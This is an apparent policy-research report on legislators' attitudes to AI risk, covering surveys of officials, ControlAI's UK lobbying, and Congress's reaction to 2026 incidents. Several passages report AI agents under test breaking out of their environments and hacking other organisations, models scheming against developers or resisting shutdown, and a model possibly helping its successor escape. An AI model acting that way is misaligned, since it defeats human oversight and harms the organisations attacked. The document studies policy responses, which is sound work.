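In 2019, a Republican legislator in Idaho proposed requiring software that assesses defendants before trial to be free of racial bias. Opponents denied that such bias existed. The sponsor then dropped that requirement but kept one that opened the software to public inspection, and the bill passed unanimously. That year, Illinois legislators from both parties agreed that employers should tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, a group of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race.

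In Colorado, two bills show that the subject of a bill can affect legislators' votes more than the technology does. Debate over a 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI became a dispute about racial discrimination, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. In 2022, a bill on facial recognition passed with support from both parties, including some vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

None of these bills was about AI escaping human control. If Jacobson and colleagues are right, the parties should at first agree more easily on that problem than on racial bias, because it is new and neither party has an established position on it. That agreement might not last once legislators had to decide whether a federal agency should license AI models or how much testing should cost. The study suggests that early agreement resulted partly from weak proposals, since requiring companies to notify people is much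 less controversial than requiring them to change what they do.

### Ohio legislators and congressional aides

The more recent surveys are mostly about who should regulate AI. Forty members of Ohio's 132-seat legislature, about 30%, answered six questions in an anonymous poll on 2 March 2026. Axios described the poll in *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*.

Among the Democrats, 73% wanted federal regulation and 7% state regulation. Among the Republicans, 28% wanted federal regulation, 40% state regulation and 8% none. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, which would mean 11 Democrats and 7 Republicans favoured federal regulation. The difference between the parties is large, but it would change considerably if a few legislators changed their minds.

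The only specific harm in the published results is job loss. When asked for their main view of AI, four legislators (10%) saw it as a matter of job displacement, and one (3%) thought people should avoid it. Axios concludes that the legislators see AI as a positive development that saves time. They may, but someone who uses AI to summarize bills can still worry about where the technology is heading, as daily users in the Rutgers survey did.

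Congressional aides were less divided by party than the Ohio legislators. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports a survey by CNCT Capitol Pulse in which 57% wanted a combination of federal and state regulation and 37% wanted federal regulation only. Republican and Democratic aides supported the combination almost equally. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), which summarized the results on 3 February, notes that Congress has about 12,000 aides, with an average age of 27. Neither account gives the number of respondents or the response rate, so readers cannot judge how well the survey represents congressional aides.

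Another edition of HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 86% of aides thought the government, not private industry, should regulate AI, including 96% of those working for Democrats and 77% of those working for Republicans. This support in both parties for a government role is consistent with the state legislators' answers, but the aides only chose who should regulate AI and weren't asked what the rules should prevent.

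Surveys of Congress have come closest to asking about risk in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, from 2023 or early 2024. In that survey, 63% of senior aides and other staff said the member they worked for thought it important for Congress to prioritize laws that mitigate AI's potential risks, with 71% saying so in Democratic offices and 55% in Republican ones. But only 13% of staff expected Congress to regulate AI that year. The question about laws didn't specify any risks, and its answers are second-hand.

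Staff were no more hopeful in April 2026. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that 11% thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass before the current Congress ended (18% of Republican staff and 5% of Democratic staff). These answers are forecasts about Congress, so an aide who did not expect a framework to pass could still be very worried about AI.

### Officials compared with the public

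Officials and the public seem to agree that misuse is the greater danger. In Quinnipiac's poll of the public, 52% chose misuse and 33% chose autonomous agents attacking people. In the IST survey of officials, 72% chose misuse and 39% chose ceding agency, meaning gradually handing over decisions to AI. The two gaps aren't comparable in size, because IST's respondents could choose three threats and the surveys compared misuse with different dangers.

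The practitioners may be less likely than the public to expect people to lose control of AI. In October 2025, 63% of US adults told Yahoo/YouGov that AI would probably become too advanced for people to control. At least half of the practitioners put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 33% or lower, so they would presumably not have called it likely. But IST asked only about the next ten years, which usually lowers such estimates, and its respondents had to give a number. A member of the public who thinks the chance is 33% might well call it "somewhat likely".

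The practitioners and the public differ more clearly on what to give up for safety. In September's Reuters/Ipsos poll, US adults chose safe development over keeping a lead on other countries by 73% to 23%. The practitioners chose safety over speed by only 32% to 29%. Excluding those who wanted a balance, about 52% of the practitioners and 76% of the public chose safety. Some of this gap may come from the wording, and some from the July incidents, which occurred between the two surveys. But people who have spent their careers competing with other countries may also worry more about falling behind.

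### Questions that surveys haven't asked legislators

Every survey here that reached elected officials or congressional aides stopped short of asking directly about loss of control.

| Officials | Number who answered | Closest question to loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| National security practitioners, 2026 (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | 111 from 350 invitations | How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? |
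| US local officials, 2022 and 2023 (Hatz and colleagues) | 524 and 504; no response rate | Will AI's overall effect up to 2100 be positive or negative? |
| British MPs, 2023 (Appraise) | 108 of 650 | How do they feel about the speed of AI development? |
| US state legislators, 2021–22 (Jacobson and colleagues) | 129 of 7,355 | Are AI's social and ethical risks a major concern? |
| Ohio legislators, 2026 (Axios) | 40 of 132 | What is their main view of AI? |
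| Congressional staff, 2023 or early 2024 (Punchbowl News) | No figure | Does their member want to prioritize laws on AI's potential risks? |

*The questions are paraphrased.*

None of these surveys measures how likely legislators think it is that AI will escape human control, how much that worries them, or whether they fear misuse or autonomous agents more. The surveys also don't cover what level of risk legislators would accept, or whether they would vote for a law requiring developers to show that they can shut their systems down. Pollsters have asked voters versions of most of these questions many times.

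Researchers could fill part of the gap cheaply by asking legislators the same questions that pollsters ask the public. They should also ask legislators to guess how their constituents would answer, since a legislator who shares voters' fear but thinks it is rare has little reason to act. Getting enough replies would be harder. At the 2% response rate that Jacobson and colleagues got, emailing every state legislator in the country would produce fewer than 150 answers, probably from those most interested in AI.

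Before the incidents of July 2026, no survey had recorded what legislators thought about loss of control, so even a good survey now couldn't show whether the incidents changed their minds.

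## What makes legislators take up the issue

Without surveys of legislators on loss of control, researchers can look at how they respond when someone contacts them about AI. In an American experiment, state legislators showed about as much interest in a story about AI as in expert information. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI has persuaded more than 100 politicians to sign a statement about superintelligence, and one of them has introduced a bill the group drafted. It is harder to tell whether any of these legislators became more worried.

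### Stories and expert information

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested whether legislators respond better to expertise or to stories. In late 2021, they and an AI think tank emailed webinar invitations to more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They randomly assigned each office to receive a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, only basic facts about the think tank and a link to its website.

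Each kind of email came in two versions. One presented AI as a matter of economic and technological competition, for example through a story about the rivalry between the United States and China. The other was about ethics and AI's effects on society. One of its stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether someone clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Engagement was 28% higher among offices that received expert information than in the control group, and 34% higher among those that received a story. These increases are relative, so if 10% of the control group had engaged, the rates for the other two groups would be about 12.8% and 13.4%. Emails about ethics drew as much engagement as emails about competition.

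Legislative offices engaged more in states where the legislature had more staff and longer sessions, and in states with less experience of AI policy. Legislators may be easiest to interest while an issue is new to them, but states with less experience of AI policy also differ from the others in many other ways.

In a later summary, Schiff and Schiff call stories "at least as persuasive" as expert information, but the experiment measured interest rather than persuasion. An aide who thinks facial recognition works well might click on the Williams story to see what critics are complaining about, while a legislator who already worries about AI might not bother. The control email also gave recipients less reason to click, since a think tank's home page is rarely as interesting as a story about a wrongful arrest. Attending a webinar takes more effort than clicking, but people do it to learn about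 a subject as well as to support a cause.

Opening an email shows even less, because it may only mean that the subject line interested an aide. COMPASS's *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?* describes five emails about research that a team sent to roughly 3,000 US state legislators in summer 2020, and 46% of the legislators opened none of them.

Stories may also help catch legislators' attention on subjects other than AI. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials on substance use, each with 5,946 to 11,212 emails. But the recipients were legislators who had already championed the subject, and an email that catches their attention may not change their minds.

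The AI experiment took place a year before ChatGPT was released, and none of its examples involved AI escaping human control. Campaigners who raised that subject in 2021 would have had to describe a hypothetical event. Since July 2026 they have had real break-ins to describe, so the experiment would be worth repeating with one of those as the story.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI's staff contact a politician, hold a briefing, ask for a signature on a campaign statement, encourage the politician to speak publicly, and then help with debates, amendments and bills. García Martínez, who leads the group's work with parliamentarians in Britain, describes how this works there in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025).

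ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began, so its staff wrote to politicians, followed up repeatedly and asked everyone they met for introductions. In briefings of about 45 minutes, staff first show the politician the 2023 statement on extinction risk and its signatories, because García Martínez found that a campaigner lacks the authority to make the claim alone. They then explain that developers train AI systems rather than programming them line by line, and may describe laboratory tests in which AI models schemed against their developers. Newspaper articles and ControlAI's own polls help show that the public cares.

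The pitch combines several possible sources of concern, so a politician who signs afterwards might be responding to the scientists' names, the laboratory tests, the polls or the campaigner's charm. García Martínez seems to think the names matter most, at least at the start. Baroness Cass, a member of the House of Lords, gave a similar reason in a January 2026 debate, saying that if AI executives were worried, so was she.

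In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports 140 first briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Politicians attended 126, and only staff attended the other 14. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

The fullest assessment of the campaign is a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on a draft. They disclose these ties, but the assessment is not independent, and most of its figures come from ControlAI.

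By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed the statement, including 93 at Westminster. ControlAI had 9 to 15 staff, about three of whom lobbied the British parliaments. It had held more than 160 meetings, and 48.5% of the politicians it met who didn't already support the campaign signed afterward. A year earlier, García Martínez had put that rate at one in three.

This rate excludes everyone who ignored the invitation. Suppose ControlAI had written to 1,000 politicians, met 160 and signed up 78. It would have converted about half of those it met but less than 8% of those it contacted. The true number of invitations would be a better guide to how receptive Parliament is than the conversion rate.

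Many signatories also seem to have signed without a briefing. If each of the 160 meetings was with a different politician and 48.5% of them signed, the meetings would account for about 78 of the 125 signatures, leaving 47 unexplained. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but according to the assessment, these led to only 5 to 10 signatures. Some of the remaining signatories probably signed because colleagues had, which fits García Martínez's account of supporters introducing other politicians.

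### How fast support grew

García Martínez writes that support began to spread faster once the campaign had 40 to 50 supporters. The totals only partly support this. If a third of the first 70 politicians signed, the campaign had about 23 supporters in mid-May 2025. CARE's *Parliamentarians call for AI regulation* (2025) reports that it had more than 100 by December, a gain of roughly 11 a month. Growth then slowed, and the next 25 or so took about five months. ControlAI may have already persuaded the most receptive politicians, or its staff may have spent more of their time on debates and amendments.

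The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed, but the ranking depends on whether one counts all signatories or only MPs. About half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster signatories were MPs, so it recruited around three MPs a month over the 16 months assessed. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, or seven a month. The 16 months also begin in December 2024, while García Martínez dates the first requests for signatures to September.

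Still, the People's Pledge had a familiar cause, well-connected leaders and a sympathetic press. ControlAI had none of these, and what it achieved with three lobbyists is impressive even if the comparison overstates it. Its campaign also shows that legislators can take up an issue without much pressure from voters.

### What lawmakers knew and how they objected

Most of the politicians knew little about AI before the briefings. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with it, mainly from using chatbots for simple tasks such as getting help with a speech. One aide said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". Many were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to do so.

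Lack of time explains much of this. An MP typically has three to five staff, who mostly deal with constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff. Several MPs and aides said that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that they were glad to hear about the risks. A briefing was probably the longest conversation many of these politicians had ever had about losing control of AI, and they heard only one side.

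Some politicians objected that the heads of AI companies exaggerate how powerful their products are in order to attract investment. ControlAI's staff reply that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI scientists, give the same warning, and that some AI company employees were prepared to forfeit millions of dollars in shares to speak out. This is a good answer to the objection, although the people giving the warning could be sincere and still be wrong.

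One politician trusted company boards to stop any dangerous project. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm. Others were defeatist, pointing out that governments haven't even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. ControlAI answers that this is a reason to act before a technology is released. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what a single politician could do, and staff now bring up practical steps earlier.

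These objections are mostly about motives and practicality. Few seem to have been about whether superintelligence is possible, but politicians who doubt it may be too polite to say so. García Martínez warns that they won't tell a visitor "I think this is stupid", and those who think so are also less likely to accept a meeting.

### From signatures to a bill

On 8 January 2026, the House of Lords debated how to keep advanced AI controllable. Lord Fairfax, the Conservative peer who opened the debate, thanked ControlAI for help preparing his speech, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). He also cited the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, who had warned about AI systems that might evade human control.

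Some speeches closely resembled ControlAI's briefings. Lord Goldsmith quoted Anthropic's chief executive as saying that people understand perhaps 3% of how AI systems work, and Baroness Foster said that developers grow modern AI rather than building it piece by piece. García Martínez gives both points as examples of memorable arguments. Baroness Kidron spoke instead about Britain's dependence on American technology companies, and Lord Colgrain about fraud, deepfakes and business confidence. Baroness Bennett was sceptical about human-level AI and spoke mostly about power cuts and damaged data cables.

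Peers questioned ministers about superintelligence again on 26 January, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). They returned to the subject on 3 February, when Lord Leong replied that the government would legislate where necessary, but carefully (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

On 18 March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. ControlAI worked on the proposal, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The shutdown power would cover loss of control and some cases of misuse, such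 as criminals using AI to attack a power grid. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

Sobel went further on 8 September by introducing a bill to ban superintelligence. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted it. The bill covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". It would restrict work leading towards such systems, create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a global ban. It is one of the few legislative proposals whose definition centres on loss of control.

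The bill has little chance of becoming law. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, which politicians often do to raise awareness, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to ask for support. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that 15 of them were former ministers. The government said the bill was not the right approach, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was considering narrower measures on national security. A month later, ministers still disagreed about how far any rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

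The issue has also reached MPs through a parliamentary committee. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, discusses a power to stop dangerous AI. The committee argues on economic grounds that Britain will benefit from AI only if people trust it, and that AI agents that broke out of tests and into government systems have damaged that trust. On 19 November, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to open the Commons chamber's first debate on regulating advanced AI. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reports that Lake planned to call for binding rules and cited similar incidents.

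### What a signature shows

A politician can sign ControlAI's statement without thinking that extinction is likely or that superintelligence will arrive soon. The statement begins by reporting that scientists and company heads have called extinction risk from AI a priority, which is true whether or not the reader agrees with them. It then says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI. It doesn't mention human control.

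Signing may also be a polite way to end a meeting. García Martínez sensibly treats signatures as better evidence than compliments, but a backbench politician gives up very little by signing. On the other hand, aides and MPs had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". If they were right that signing carried some risk of ridicule, more than 100 people signed despite it.

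Actions that ask for more have attracted fewer politicians.

| What politicians did | How many | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| Signed ControlAI's statement | 93 at Westminster and 32 elsewhere, by May 2026 | Binding rules for the most powerful AI |
| Signed the letter to the prime minister | More than 70 MPs and peers, September 2026 | A ban on superintelligence and an international agreement |
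| Sponsored the shutdown amendment | 11 MPs, March 2026 | Emergency powers to shut down data centres and AI systems |

The drop suggests that many of the 125 signatories want some regulation but are not ready to campaign for a ban. However, the groups overlap only partly, and organisers may not have asked everyone to join each action.

Politicians can have several reasons for supporting the same campaign. Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords, has led ControlAI's push for recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. She told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that Britain relied completely on American and Chinese models, and her idea of success included large investment in British AI as well as guardrails on superintelligence. An opposition politician might sign partly to draw attention to a promise that the Labour government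 hasn't kept. The number of signatures therefore can't measure politicians' fear of superintelligence, though that fear may be sincere.

The record also can't show how many politicians ControlAI persuaded, because nobody tracked a comparable group who weren't briefed. Politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are probably already more interested in the issue than those who don't. ControlAI helped Fairfax with a speech, but he was already worried about AI. He told the Lords that he had first spoken there about its dangers as a peer in his twenties, after reading a book on the subject.

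García Martínez also mentions deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development as outside influences. The break-ins of July 2026 can't explain the 125 signatures, which ControlAI had collected by May, but they may explain some of the support for the September letter. Sobel had already endorsed a prohibition in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), basing the case on warnings from experts and AI companies. The incidents gave him a new argument, and in July 2026 he called for action after an "early warning shot".

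### Whether campaigns manufacture the fear

A sceptic could reasonably suspect that much of this activity is the work of one organisation. ControlAI wrote the statement, helped Fairfax with the speech, worked on the amendment, drafted the bill and published the letter. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as one of ControlAI's backers. Someone who read separate news reports of these events might think that dozens of politicians had become alarmed independently.

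The campaigners reply that they are passing on a warning researchers had already given. Funding can explain why a politician in Cardiff or Belfast heard it in a given month, but not why the researchers gave it. Hinton, Bengio and many other researchers signed the 2023 statement more than a year before ControlAI's first briefings. AI experts also expect more harm from AI than the public does, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

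That reply is convincing about where the warning came from, but less so about how campaigners present it. Experts disagree about the danger, but a politician who reads a list of famous signatories sees who is worried and not who declined to sign. If briefings leave politicians thinking that nearly all researchers expect disaster, the campaign has exaggerated what researchers believe.

Some politicians raised another version of the charge in briefings, that AI companies promote the fear to attract investment. Some governments also distrust the companies' motives. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson who complained of "fearmongering" in response to the September essay by Anthropic's chief executive. China competes with American AI companies and has its own reasons to object to what they say.

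In Britain, AI companies have little reason to want ControlAI to succeed, since it wants to prohibit what several of them are trying to build. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, accuses them of lobbying governments to stall regulation. The companies have better access to ministers. Lgonza's assessment counts at least 530 documented ministerial meetings on AI with industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. However, many of those meetings may have been about subjects such as investment or public services, and meeting companies is part of a minister's job. Lobbying against regulation also doesn't prove that a company's warnings about AI are sincere, since it could exaggerate AI's power to investors while asking ministers for weak rules.

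Lawmakers can also come to support AI regulation without fearing superintelligence. Westminster Brief reports that one peer, in a Lords speech on a separate AI bill, argued for legislation because hiring software was rejecting young people without their knowledge. If campaigners for a ban count such support as concern about losing control of AI, they will overstate how many politicians share their fear.

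### How to tell persuasion from selection

ControlAI could test its effect by choosing at random which politicians to invite first. Researchers would then compare everyone invited, including those who declined, with everyone still waiting. Worried politicians are more likely to accept, but that would not bias this comparison. The political scientist Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center about running a similar experiment in an American state legislature. Zelizer met about 75 legislators and briefed each of them on four bills chosen at random from 16, using the bills without a briefing as a comparison.

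In the British case, independent researchers should ask both groups in confidence how likely they think loss of control is, how much it worries them and how far they think experts agree. They should also count each group's questions, speeches and sponsored amendments. They should repeat the survey months later, because among the public, the effect of a politician's statement about job losses had vanished after two months. The main difficulty is that politicians who attend briefings may persuade colleagues on the waiting list, as García Martínez says supporters do, which would make the campaign look less effective than it is.

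An easier test would use existing records. Parliament publishes what its members say, so if ControlAI released the dates of its first contacts with them, researchers could check who had already mentioned the danger. If many had, that would suggest the campaign mostly finds and organises people who are already worried. If hardly anyone had mentioned superintelligence before a briefing and many did soon afterwards, persuasion would be a more likely explanation.

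Researchers testing whether the fear is manufactured would also need to study politicians whom no campaign has reached. If those politicians raise loss of control after reading research or hearing from security officials, their concern doesn't depend on lobbyists. Some politicians question experts directly, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights did when it took evidence from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety. But a campaign can influence whom a committee invites, so researchers would have to trace who suggested each witness.

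Politicians' reactions to reassuring evidence would also help show whom they are following. If researchers found a reliable way to keep advanced AI under control, and most of the scientists on ControlAI's list withdrew their warning, politicians who had been following the scientists should become less worried. Those who kept repeating the old talking points would look more like followers of the campaign.

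## Political attention before and after the AI agent incidents of 2026

In the second half of 2026, members of Congress talked far more than before about losing control of AI, but they left for the midterm elections without passing a safety law. Public opinion seems to have moved less. Three events within eight weeks may have caused the increase in Congress. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems. In the second week of September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, and AI companies asked the government to regulate them.

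### Congress before the incidents

Before the incidents, only about 20 of the 535 members of Congress had publicly taken human-level AI seriously, according to *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post used one AI model to search the web for every member's statements on AI and another to score the members on how seriously they took human-level AI, how much they feared for humanity, and how far they saw AI as a race with China. The search found no substantial quotes from 151 members (28%). Most of those who had spoken about AI mentioned China.

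The post lists 21 members by name, 10 of them Republicans. Judging by its short descriptions, six of the Republicans and one of the Democrats cared only or mainly about beating China. The other 14 members, only four of them Republicans, seemed to have at least some concern about safety.

The author calls the scores noisy and checked only some of them by hand. Members may also have talked about AI at local meetings that no search engine covers. A commenter who works in politics pointed out that a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill on it. The review therefore measures policy attention only roughly and is a poor guide to what members believe.

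Some members of Congress were openly uneasy about AI by the spring. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Representative Min's office, describes a roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held with executives and academics on 16 April. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, doubted that Congress would set sensible rules and compared the situation ten years on to a house on fire.

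Most worries at the roundtable were about other things, such as federal workers typing sensitive data into chatbots, fake pornography, energy use and AI in the war with Iran. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a military AI might refuse to take lethal action on moral grounds. That is also a fear of AI disobeying people, but not the kind that safety campaigners have in mind.

However, April is an imperfect baseline because concern about AI was already elevated. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model it offered only to selected customers because of its hacking ability, and many at the roundtable were worried about it.

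Legislators had also started writing bills before July. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published in early June. Within a week, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that some Democrats wanted to compromise with Republicans while others wanted much broader rules. Legislators were therefore already proposing rules and disagreeing about them before anyone outside OpenAI and Anthropic had heard about the break-ins.

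### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists have studied for decades how sudden events change what legislators work on. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In Birkland's account, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and officials learn of the event at almost the same time, which gives an industry little chance to manage the news. The standard example is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade, and it passed a law the year after the spill.

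John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why many such events lead to no new law. Kingdon argued that passing one usually takes a problem that officials recognise, a proposal already worked out, and favourable politics. A policy window is a short period when advocates can bring all three together. It can open after a disaster or after an election changes who is in charge. It closes when the event drops out of the news, when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, or when they can't agree on a proposal.

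The July break-ins only partly fit Birkland's definition. The news was sudden and suggested that worse could follow. But the known damage was to a few organisations' computers, and the companies decided when to tell the public. Anthropic had taken months to notice its own incidents. A resignation fits even less well, since it harms nobody. If Birkland's theory explains the events of 2026, the break-ins should have drawn more attention from politicians than the resignation did.

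### July and August

The earliest organised response came from House Democrats. On 10 August, less than three weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) wrote to the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, asking for public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. They described the break-ins as a possible "canary in the coal mine" and wanted the executives to testify under oath.

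All 19 signers of the letter were Democrats, and none is among the 21 members named in the LessWrong post, so the incidents seem to have brought in new people. One was Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who had talked in April about the war with Iran, energy use and the climate. However, the letter also warned that AI could displace millions of workers, so some members may have signed mainly because of jobs.

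House Democrats also sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). But Democrats were in the minority, and only Johnson could make the companies' chief executives testify.

Republican leaders were less visible. Ted Cruz, the Texas senator who chairs the Commerce Committee, had cancelled a session on AI legislation planned for before the August recess, preferring to work on child safety. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, told Reuters in late July that he had been working on an AI bill "for quite a while".

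### One break-in, three descriptions

Politicians could reasonably describe the OpenAI break-in as a loss of control, because the agent broke out of its test environment; as a cybersecurity problem, because it hacked into another company; or as corporate negligence, because OpenAI had set up the test.

| Description | Who used it | What it suggests doing |
|---|---|---|
| AI escaping human control | House Democrats, asking whether a model had helped its successor to escape | Require a way to shut AI systems down |
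| A cybersecurity threat | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, warning about damage to "our cyber infrastructure" | Have the government test AI systems for dangerous abilities |
| Corporate negligence | Casar and colleagues, asking about "potential negligence"; Hawley, calling OpenAI's conduct "reckless" | Question executives under oath and make companies responsible for preventing harm |

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, appears in two rows because politicians rarely keep to one description. Mixing descriptions probably helps to build support, because a member of Congress who finds talk of rogue AI far-fetched can still be angry with a company that let its software attack another firm.

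A scare about one risk can lead to a law about another. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Cruz described his bill as addressing catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Those risks mostly come from misuse. A bill written around them might do little about an agent that exceeds its instructions, depending on how the bill defines a catastrophe.

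The choice of description also affects how to count political attention. Searching members' statements for the words "loss of control" would miss the letter from Casar and colleagues, which doesn't use the phrase, but counting every mention of the break-in would include members who saw it as ordinary carelessness.

### The resignation in September

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and the AI industry, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Rozen reported for Reuters on 10 September that the accusations had spread rapidly on X and that Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, had called Coxon "correct". Hubinger added that he and others "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

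According to Rozen, a wider range of lawmakers reacted than had responded to earlier warnings by AI company employees, including some who did not often take part in debates about AI. Democrats led the calls for new rules, but some Republicans joined them. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked Johnson to convene a special session on AI.

Rozen's report names eight lawmakers who spoke out or wrote to OpenAI that week. Four of them (Hawley, Richard Blumenthal, Chris Murphy and Nathaniel Moran) were already on the LessWrong post's list, while the other four (Cruz, Luna, Patty Murray and Mark Kelly) were not. These eight are only examples, but they suggest that the resignation brought in new lawmakers and gave existing advocates an occasion to speak. The party split was also more even than in August, with four Republicans and four Democrats.

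On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry must slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day. The next day, the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, told ABC News that lawmakers needed to "act urgently" (*House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). By mid-September, McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) described a broader willingness in Congress to regulate AI development.

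Some evidence suggests that the alarm was not very deep. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports many public expressions of concern, but also that Republican senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, according to several who attended. Senators' private discussions may be a better guide to their priorities than what they tell reporters.

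### The bills and who stopped them

By mid-September, members had at least six competing plans for AI safety.

| Plan | What it would do | What stood in its way |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune's draft | Make developers responsible for trying to prevent catastrophes; let the government block unsafe models; override state AI laws | The senators could not agree on its terms |
| Obernolte and Trahan's bill | Make large developers publish safety plans; override state laws on AI development for three years | Some Democrats and safety advocates opposed overriding state laws |
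| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks, including loss of control | Senate leaders had not scheduled a vote |
| Lieu and Moran's bill | Require a shutdown switch; let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Too few supporters for a House vote |
| Kennedy's bill | Require a shutdown switch that companies control | Rand Paul objected |
| Sanders' bill | Ban superintelligence | No date for a vote |

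*Terms and progress as Stan, Roll Call and the reports below describe them, September 2026.*

Most of the plans that deal directly with loss of control came from people who were already concerned. Hawley, Blumenthal, Sanders, Ted Lieu and Moran are all on the LessWrong post's list. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research were already discussing how Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defined loss of control. The incidents gave the bill's sponsors a better argument. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, quotes their letter to Senate leaders, which said that recent hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. Kingdon expected advocates to behave this way, keeping a proposal ready until a problem comes along to justify it.

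The draft by Cruz, Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar had the most powerful sponsors. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that people close to the talks called Coxon's resignation the main motive for it. The resignation can't fully explain the bill, because Thune had been working on it in July, and aides say it builds on a measure that he and Klobuchar got through committee in the previous Congress. The resignation may have made the senators hurry.

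The senators in the bipartisan AI safety talks didn't hurry for long. On 11 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that they differed over how far to go. They also disagreed about who would run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

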